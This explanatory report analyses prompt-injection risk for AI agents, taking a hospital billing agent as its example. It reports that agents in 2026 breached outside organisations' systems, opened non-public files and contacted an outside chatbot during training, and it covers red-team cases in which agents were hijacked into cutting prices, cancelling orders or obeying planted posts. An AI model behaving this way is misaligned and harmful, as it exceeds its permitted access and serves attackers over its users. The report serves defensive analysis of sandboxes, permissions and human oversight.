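If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Cutting the rate to 0.05% would reduce this to about 10%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because attacks almost never work in some scenarios and work repeatedly in others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 in the 37 scenarios that count towards the published rates. If these had been independent and evenly spread, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 scenarios. Participants succeeded in only 13. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 in this competition was therefore 0.5% per attempt and 35% per scenario, and a developer could truthfully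 advertise either figure.

A different Gray Swan test used attacks that the firm considered very strong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that against Opus 4.5, these attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate within 100 attempts would have been 99%.

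Benchmark results can also depend on which attacks are counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, gives the older Opus 4.5 an attack success rate of only 16.5% within 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. By then, Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had stopped including attacks by the user, which are a different threat from hostile text in an email.

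Attackers can also spread their attempts over many firms, so even a small hospital group that nobody has singled out faces some risk.

### What the newest models achieve

Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The table below gives results from the Opus 4.6 card, published in February 2026, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. In computer use and coding, an automated attacker called Shade makes 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser test, there are ten attempts at each scenario. All results are for models that reason at length before acting.

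| Model | Setting | Extra safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | None | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | On | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | None | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | None | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Coding | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
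| Opus 4.8 | Browser | None | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Auto mode | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Browser | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Browser | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeed at nearly the same rate per attempt in computer use and coding. But all of the roughly 15 successes in computer use came from one scenario, while those in coding came from about a third of the scenarios. A firm whose tasks resembled the other 13 computer-use scenarios would have little to fear from this attacker, however long it kept trying, but a firm can't easily tell in advance whether its tasks do.

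Opus 5 also did well on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic says were chosen because they worked on many models. Without extra safeguards, it failed 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. The best model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, failed 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0%.

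OpenAI has since improved as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate isn't directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because OpenAI used a larger set of attacks. That set is probably harder than Anthropic's, since Sol's rate was 27.0% on it and 20.0% on Anthropic's. Scaled in the same proportion, Astra's rate would be about 6% on Anthropic's set, still three times the rate for Opus 5. Astra was also tested with its safeguards on, while Opus 5 was tested without them.

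In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, compared with 96.23% for Sol. Astra's failure rate was about one-eighteenth of Sol's in these tests, but about a third of Sol's on the Gray Swan attacks. Part of this difference arises because OpenAI's rate is per attempt, while Gray Swan's is within 15 attempts. But OpenAI also trains its models against automated attackers like those in its tests, so outside tests are better evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar attacks.

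A low failure rate can also be for the wrong kind of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, but against 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive in emails, web pages or files. The billing office would mostly face indirect attacks.

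OpenAI also tested whether agents follow instructions from other agents. During a browsing task, the agent could reach a simulated message board with posts encouraging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra sometimes used the board but never followed the instructions, even though OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour.

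Anthropic and OpenAI ran most of these tests themselves, and buyers often have less evidence about other suppliers' agents. A VentureBeat comparison made after the Opus 4.8 card came out in May 2026 found no published prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models. The hospital should be wary of choosing an agent to read strangers' emails when its developer publishes no such results.

### Whether anyone has solved the browser problem

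Opus 5's attack success rate in the browser was zero only with auto mode on. The result led to some optimistic headlines, including The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article does mention this condition. Auto mode adds two programs around the model, and an attack has to get past both. One inspects what the agent reads and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction, and the other blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

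These safeguards seem to have done more to stop attacks than the model itself did. They cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.08% (one in 1,290) for Opus 4.8, and from 29.7% to zero for Claude Mythos 5. Without auto mode, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 had a success rate of 0.93% for attacks, lower than that of Opus 5.

If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might meet, attackers might still be able to breach up to 2.3% of all such scenarios within ten attempts, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers would also look for weak points that a random sample might miss.

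A bigger problem is that attackers adapt to defences. *The attacker moves second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, is about attacks designed to beat a particular defence. Dziemian and colleagues note that such attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues' paper when it warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its own browser attacks came from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they could study auto mode and revise their attacks to beat it.

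Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a 0% attack success rate in computer use, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Against the same model, the new attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

Later models show a similar pattern. In February, attackers breached Opus 4.6 in 2% of browser scenarios and no coding scenarios. In the July card, they breached the newer Opus 4.8 in 63% of browser scenarios and 58% of coding ones. Stronger attacks probably explain at least part of the rise, though Opus 4.8 may have been much easier to fool. The zero for Opus 5 could rise sharply when attacks next improve.

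Still, there are good reasons to think auto mode will be harder for attackers to beat than a filter on incoming text. OpenAI argues that such filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The task is sometimes easier for auto mode's second program, which can block a payment to an unknown account without determining whether an insurer's email is honest. It is weaker against harmful actions that look routine, such as marking an important email as read.

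The evidence therefore supports the claim that auto mode stops nearly all of the attacks skilled people had prepared by July 2026, but not that the problem is solved. A better test would be to pay outsiders to attack the finished product for months and let them learn from each failure. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which participants would attack the model directly.

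### Attacks on products that people use

Researchers have also hijacked agents outside purpose-built test environments. Both the shared document that Schneier describes and the malicious email that succeeded in half of OpenAI's tests were used against ChatGPT.

TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* covers seven weaknesses that the security firm Tenable found in ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They could let an attacker plant hidden commands and steal private data. Some involved ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, so a compromised memory could affect unrelated conversations. OpenAI fixed some weaknesses in GPT-5, but others remained.

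The company Andon Labs built an agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on, then let it attack the real one. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

The vending machine case also weakens the argument that real attackers know too little to succeed, because GPT-Red practised on a copy of the machine. But someone who bought the hospital's agent to practise on would still have to guess how the hospital had set it up.

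Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations, which show that attacks on real products can work but not how often criminals try them or succeed. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT are attempts to extract private information from a conversation, and that the model refuses in most cases it knows of. Developers may undercount successful attacks, because users can't report a well-hidden attack they never noticed.

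The hospital can still estimate its losses from an assumed success rate. Suppose its agent reads ten hostile emails a month and each has a 0.2% chance of success, the rate for Opus 5 on a single attempt in the Gray Swan benchmark. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 21%, and the expected number is 0.24. If a hijacked agent could lose at most €500, attacks would cost the hospital an average of at most €120 a year, far less than the €14,400 of clerks' time the agent might save. If it could cause a €500,000 privacy breach, the average cost could reach €120,000 a year.

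## Whether narrow permissions can contain an agent that goes wrong

Hostile emails could cost the hospital an average of €120 or €120,000 a year, depending on what a hijacked billing agent could do. Permissions limit what the agent can do, even when the model does exactly what an attacker wants. For example, the software that carries out tool calls can block a payment to an unknown bank account, however convincing the email was.

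For many tasks, a firm can make an agent's permissions narrow enough to prevent serious harm and still leave the agent useful, though critics doubt this. The drawbacks of narrowing permissions vary a lot, and many firms give agents far more access than the agents need.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and refusing access to any agent that isn't on a trusted register. With its own account, a hospital's billing agent doesn't inherit all of a clerk's permissions, and the hospital can switch it off without locking anyone out. Keys that expire after an hour are less useful to a thief than permanent ones. The agencies also recommend an allow-list that names the tools an agent may use and blocks all others.

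A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can run code without touching the rest. It suits coding agents because nobody can list in advance every command they will need. But users often have to turn it on themselves. According to *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a blog post by the security company Sophos, this is true of the personal agent software OpenClaw, whose documentation describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary".

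Spending caps and delays limit financial losses. Suppose the billing agent can refund at most €500 at a time and €2,000 a day. If someone hijacked it and nobody noticed for three days, the hospital would lose at most €6,000. A one-day delay before refunds left the account would also give a clerk time to cancel some of them.

An allow-list of tools isn't enough by itself, because an attacker may get the agent to misuse an approved tool, such as by sending a refund to a different account. *ToolFence* (2026) proposes a separate permission for each task that covers the tool, its effect, the details of the request and a budget. Ordinary code then checks every call against that permission. For example, a hospital could let the agent pay €180 once, to the account on file for one patient.

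These limits protect money better than confidential data. The hospital can cancel a delayed refund, but it can't take back a diagnosis that has reached a stranger. One email could contain thousands of diagnoses, so the hospital has to prevent even the first leak.

### The confused deputy

Employees as well as outsiders can get an agent to do things they don't have permission to do themselves. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad access to company devices so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, even though the employee doesn't have permission to delete them.

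If an agent is allowed to delete files, checking only the agent's permissions would not stop it from deleting them for someone who isn't. The software also needs to check what the person making the request is allowed to do. That works when each employee logs in separately, but it doesn't stop an attacker who puts an instruction in an email to a clerk, because the clerk did ask the agent to process her mail. To stop that, the software must either track which parts of a request came from outside or deny the agent some of its powers.

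### Three powers that are dangerous together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attack on ChatGPT that Schneier describes relied on all three. People easily overlook the third, because any tool that loads an image or shows the user a link can send data to an outsider. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness. Most of the suppliers fixed it quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But they can't protect users who recreate the combination by connecting tools from different suppliers.

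Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of these three things within a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. Deleting a file or paying a bill counts as changing something, so the rule covers more than data theft. An agent that needs all three abilities should be supervised, through a person's approval or another reliable check.

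The hospital's billing agent has all three properties. The traveller's rebooking agent also has them if its flight listings include text from outsiders, and in that case Meta's rule would require her to approve the payment.

### Taking one power away from an email assistant

Meta applies its rule to an assistant that summarises new mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies.

Suppose an email agent reads only mail from people the user trusts, such as colleagues. It can still find documents and arrange meetings within the team, but it can't sort enquiries from new customers, answer complaints or summarise newsletters, which make up most of some people's mail. A trusted colleague might also forward a hostile message without realising it is hostile.

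If the assistant instead loses access to private data, it can answer strangers' questions about opening hours, but it can't look up what the user promised a client last week. An inbox is private, so this restriction removes most of the reason to have an email assistant. Meta's example of an agent without access to private data is one in a test environment.

The third option is to let the assistant read everything but require approval before it sends or deletes anything. The user keeps summaries, searches and drafts but loses automatic replies and filing. For most people this is probably the smallest loss, although the assistant then helps the user rather than working unattended.

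Meta would also let this version write to trusted recipients without approval, which is riskier than it looks. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that a hijacked assistant could email a coworker and ask them to approve a sensitive action or ignore an alert. It could also hide private data in a draft using invisible characters, so even a careful user might approve it.

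The software must also block less obvious ways for data to leave, such as links. In ChatGPT, OpenAI uses a check called Safe Url, designed to detect when a link would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. If the check detects this, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the link.

An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has during a session. Meta suggests letting an agent search the web, then permanently cutting off its outside communication before it opens internal systems. Meta's hypothetical coding agent can access and change internal systems but reads only material from verified authors. This restriction may suit coding better than email, since much of what a programmer needs to read comes from colleagues.

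Meta admits that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person to approve each action would be disruptive. The rule also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. An email assistant that followed it could still draft a reply with the wrong date.

### Designs that stop outside text from choosing actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that does harm. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

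- The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results.
- The model lists all its tool calls before it reads any outside text, then carries them out.
- A separate model reads each document and returns only a very restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice.
- One model has tools but never reads outside text, while a second reads the text but has no tools.
- The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives, and the program then does the work.
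- The system deletes the user's own words once they have served their purpose, so that they can't influence the final answer.

The second design would suit someone who asks an agent to send today's schedule to her boss. The agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry could change the text of that email, but it couldn't add another email or redirect this one.

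The researchers think that planning first would limit an email assistant only slightly, because the content of a message should rarely change what the assistant does or in what order. But they think general-purpose agents that depend on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Their designs remove some of an agent's freedom, which makes it more like a workflow. Some engineers would see this as a reason to use a workflow in the first place.

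### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that combines the fourth and fifth designs above with rules about where data may go.

Suppose a clerk asks the billing agent to refund a patient the amount stated in an insurer's letter. One model receives only her request and writes a short program to read the letter, extract the amount and claim number, look up the patient's account, and pay the refund. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns the amount and claim number. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, fixed rules check the call and the labels on its values, then allow or block it.

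This design guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the program or change their order. If the letter contains an instruction to email every patient's record to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. But a false amount in the letter would still reach the payment step. Only the rules can stop that, for example by blocking any payment whose amount doesn't match the hospital's own record of the claim.

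Those rules can stop an agent from completing many of its tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack. With the rules on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 attempts, about half as many as with the rules off, and blocked every attack in the runs that finished. About two thirds of the attacks needed a step that the program for the clerk's kind of request would never contain, so separating the two models is generally enough to stop them. The rules, which caused the drop in completed tasks, are there to stop the remaining third.

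Much of this loss seems to come from the tasks themselves. Some require the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specifies, which a rule against acting on outside data forbids. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for a system called TypeGuard on AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks with its rules off and 8 with them on, and CaMeL completed 7 in the same conditions.

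Garby and colleagues built their own agent, which can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its rules on, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the agent's task was to pay according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Tracking where data came from can't protect a user who tells the agent to obey a document an attacker wrote. The hospital can avoid this by paying from its own claim records and using letters only to find the right claim.

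CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that it misses some indirect ways for a secret to affect what a program does, and that its automatic retries can leak a little more information each time. They offer a machine-checked proof that their system closes such gaps, but the proof depends on the developer labelling data sources correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool.

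### CaMeL's successors

Several projects in 2026 extended CaMeL or looked for protection with less overhead. CaMeL checks each tool call separately, so *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules that cover a whole run. For example, a hospital might require the agent to eventually notify the patient of every refund. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents working together. It avoids one way of leaking information by not retrying failed runs, but it inherits some of CaMeL's gaps in tracking data. According to the paper, more work is needed to ensure that the agents have no hidden ways to pass on information.

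*Bounded Agents* (2026) enforces permissions differently and reports a smaller loss of utility on AgentDojo, 8.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In that test, a simulated person approved any action that needed only approval to proceed. Real staff would spend time on approvals and might approve actions they shouldn't. The result isn't directly comparable with the CaMeL rerun, which covered only banking tasks and had no one to approve actions.

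Agents that operate a computer through its screen are much harder to contain. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes the whole plan without seeing the screen, so the plan needs a branch for every pop-up and error the agent might meet. The average plan was 213 lines long, compared with 52 for the AgentDojo benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the system kept 57% of the unprotected agent's performance when it had five tries at each task, but only 28% when it had one, as a billing agent usually would.

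The plan also left room for a subtler attack, in which a fake cookie notice could send the agent down a branch the plan already contained and on to a malicious website. Rules like CaMeL's are hard to apply here because, as Foerster and colleagues note, the same click could log in or delete data, depending on where it lands. The hospital would therefore be much safer giving its agent a tool that only pays refunds than giving it control of a clerk's computer.

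### How much access firms actually give

Surveys suggest that many firms don't apply even basic limits. A widely reported one is *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance. Token Security, which sells software for controlling agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. According to the group's press release, *Survey Reveals 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 65% of the 418 respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. When an agent exceeds its scope, only 11% block the action automatically, while 38% require a person's approval and 24% require a log entry.

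Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a separate survey of 228 IT and security professionals. In that survey, 74% said agents often receive more access than necessary, 43% used accounts shared between services, and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), based on another survey for the agent security company Zenity, reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations.

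The exact percentages deserve little weight, because all three sponsors profit if firms worry about agents' access and the surveys record what professionals said, not what an audit found. The overall picture is still plausible, because broad access is easier to set up. A developer will soon notice if an agent has too little access, because tasks will fail, but may not notice that it has too much until something goes wrong.

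An agent's flexibility also makes its permissions harder to narrow. If a developer can say exactly which records and actions a task needs, she can often list its steps too, and a fixed workflow might do the job without an agent. Coding is an important exception, because a firm can confine an agent to one project's files without knowing what it will do with them.

### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

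AI developers have had trouble containing their own agents. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests it had misconfigured.

Agents from Meta and Google also reached outside systems during tests or training, and an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after the agent being trained contacted an outside chatbot. It said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards.

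### Whether containment failed or was badly done

Misconfigured boundaries caused some of these incidents, so those incidents are weak evidence against correctly configured ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic have far more security expertise than a hospital group, and they knew they were testing agents that could hack. If they make such mistakes, other firms will too. A firm deciding whether to use an agent should judge the boundary it is likely to build, which may be worse than the best one possible.

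Small flaws in a sandbox also matter more when many capable agents run at once, because each additional agent makes it more likely that one will find a flaw. More capable models may find flaws that earlier ones missed, so a sandbox that was good enough last year may not contain the next model.

The incidents are less worrying for agents with narrow tools. An agent in a hacking test can run almost any command, so its sandbox has to stop everything harmful it might try. A billing agent that can only read a claim, draft a reply and propose a refund cannot probe another company's network unless the tools themselves have a flaw. The hospital can check three simple tools much more thoroughly than it can check a sandbox.

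The incidents are therefore stronger evidence against coding and computer-use agents, which need general tools. Their users should assume that the sandbox might fail, keep passwords and private data out of it, and block internet access unless the task needs it. A coding agent can remain useful under these limits, but a personal assistant that needs someone's messages, credit card and browser becomes much less useful.

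The hospital can test many of its limits without running the model. An employee can log in with the agent's account and try to pay a stranger or send a dummy patient record outside the hospital. If either attempt works, the agent isn't ready for real claims.

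## Whether human oversight catches agents' mistakes

Suppose a patient says the hospital charged her for a consultation that never took place, and the billing agent misreads the doctor's note and wrongly refunds her €180. The agent's permissions won't stop the refund, because the amount is within the limit and the money goes to the right account. Firms mostly rely on people to catch such mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Pan and colleagues that 74% of the deployed systems they studied rely primarily on human evaluation.

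People catch obvious mistakes fairly well but often miss plausible ones, and they pay less attention when an agent asks for approval too often. Oversight therefore works best when a firm saves it for a few important decisions and gives the reviewer the facts she needs to judge them.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

A person overseeing an agent can approve each action, approve a plan, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a web-browsing system that offers all four kinds of oversight. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts, approve irreversible actions, take over the browser, and check a summary that comes with the final answer.

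When the clerk must approve each action, such as a €180 refund to a named patient, she is constantly interrupted and the agent often has to wait. Because she sees one request at a time, she can miss mistakes that don't show in a single request, such as 30 reasonable-looking refunds that all rest on the same misread rule. She also sees only what the agent proposes, so she won't notice if it forgets to bill an insurer.

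Approving the agent's planned steps takes the clerk a few minutes at the start and lets her correct a misunderstanding before it affects the work. But she can approve a sensible plan to read the doctor's note and refund any overcharge, and the agent can still misread the note. She also approves the plan before the agent opens the insurer's email, so she can't object to anything the email leads it to do.

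A user can watch a running record of what an agent does and stop it at any point, but this takes her attention for as long as the agent works. The agent can also finish a harmful action before she has read about it, so watching is a poor safeguard against irreversible mistakes. People may not keep watching, either. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

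Reviewing finished work lets the clerk check a batch of claims when she has time. This is quick if mistakes are easy to spot, but if she has to reread every doctor's note, it can take as long as doing the work herself. She also may not be able to tell from the result how the agent reached it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) is about choices that agents make during long tasks without telling the user, such as assuming something the instructions left out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people also need to supervise agents as they work. A well-hidden attack may leave no sign in the agent's summary, and a review can't stop a refund that has already been sent.

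### What a tired reviewer lets through

Suppose the billing agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a clerk reviews each action before it takes effect. If she catches 80% of the harmful actions, two take effect. If the work has tired her and she catches only 30%, seven take effect, which is three and a half times as many even though the agent is no worse than before.

Careful review is expensive. At a minute per action, reviewing 1,000 actions a day takes 16 hours and 40 minutes, which costs €500 at €30 an hour. Glancing at each request for five seconds takes a clerk under an hour and a half and costs about €42. If ten of the actions are harmful, and careful review catches 80% of them while glancing catches 30%, the hospital pays an extra €458 to stop five more. The extra spending is worthwhile only if a harmful action costs more than about €92 on average.

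The work is also monotonous. The clerk sees 99 harmless requests for every harmful one. If she approved them all unread, she would still be right 99% of the time, and the hospital might not notice for months.

The easiest improvement is to ask the reviewer to approve only irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need eight approvals, which would take only 40 minutes even at five minutes each. Staff could reverse other mistakes later if somebody noticed them.

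### How people answer permission requests

When people have to approve requests repeatedly, they stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which engineers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests. The company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Neither post gives the number of users or requests measured.

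A perfect reviewer of the billing agent would accept 99% of its requests, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired by a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. At that rate, the clerk would let through eight or nine of the ten harmful actions.

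Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue probably explains some of the drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different testers, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and people with more at stake, such as a clerk handling real money, might do much better.

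Many Claude Code users avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of these rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake by the agent, but users still seem to give more thought to one question about the whole approach than to dozens of questions about single commands.

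Anthropic now leaves most routine approvals to auto mode, the safeguard it also tested against browser attacks. In August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

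Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users generally chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic sells the product, so independent researchers should repeat both comparisons.

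Auto mode did slightly worse on mistakes that agents had made in real work. In an earlier test on 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

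Software like this may be more useful for choosing which actions a person sees. In the same set of tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If it did equally well on billing, it would flag about 12 of the agent's 1,000 daily actions, including eight of the ten harmful ones. The clerk could examine those 12 carefully, but she would never see the other two harmful actions.

### Missing mistakes that look right

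Sending the clerk fewer requests helps only if she can recognise a mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, makes that harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if this took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. The experiment didn't involve an agent, but a clerk who has to open three files to overrule an agent faces the same temptation to let a mistake stand.

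Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks in which a coding agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes wrote code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes introduced a fault that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily found the faults that caused a visible failure but often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't expose the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

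An agent's log can mislead even people who read it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to complete several tasks with Magentic-UI. When one participant was ordering food, the agent logged that it had put three items in the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two. In another task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result.

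The researchers then built a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a new test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A clearer explanation may therefore make a wrong answer more convincing, although the groups were small and a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

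People are much better at noticing visible failures, so the hospital should try to make the agent's mistakes visible. It could show the clerk the doctor's own words beside the treatment the agent entered, instead of asking whether the claim looks right. A mistake would then appear as a mismatch. The comparison wouldn't help with a treatment the agent left out, unless the display also highlighted parts of the note that the agent hadn't used.

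### Reviewing code at twice the volume

Programmers routinely review each other's work, so software companies offer some evidence of what happens when agents produce more than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity, measured by the number of pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the shared code.

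By April 2026, the average active developer at the company was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. If the figures share a baseline, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

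The code did not become obviously worse. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the shared code fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature.

A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because lax reviewers could also produce one. The revert rate is better evidence, since developers would later have to undo some of the bad code that lax reviewers let in. But it counts only faults that someone notices and fixes by undoing the change. He et al. say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

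The study is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against a slow decline. It also doesn't show whether the missing human reviews mattered. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults people used to catch, or people may never have caught many serious ones.

Reviewers sometimes give AI-written code at least as much attention as human-written code. At this company, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones after the goal was announced, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those from people, although the agents' pull requests merged faster. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests by people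 working with AI close without any explicit review.

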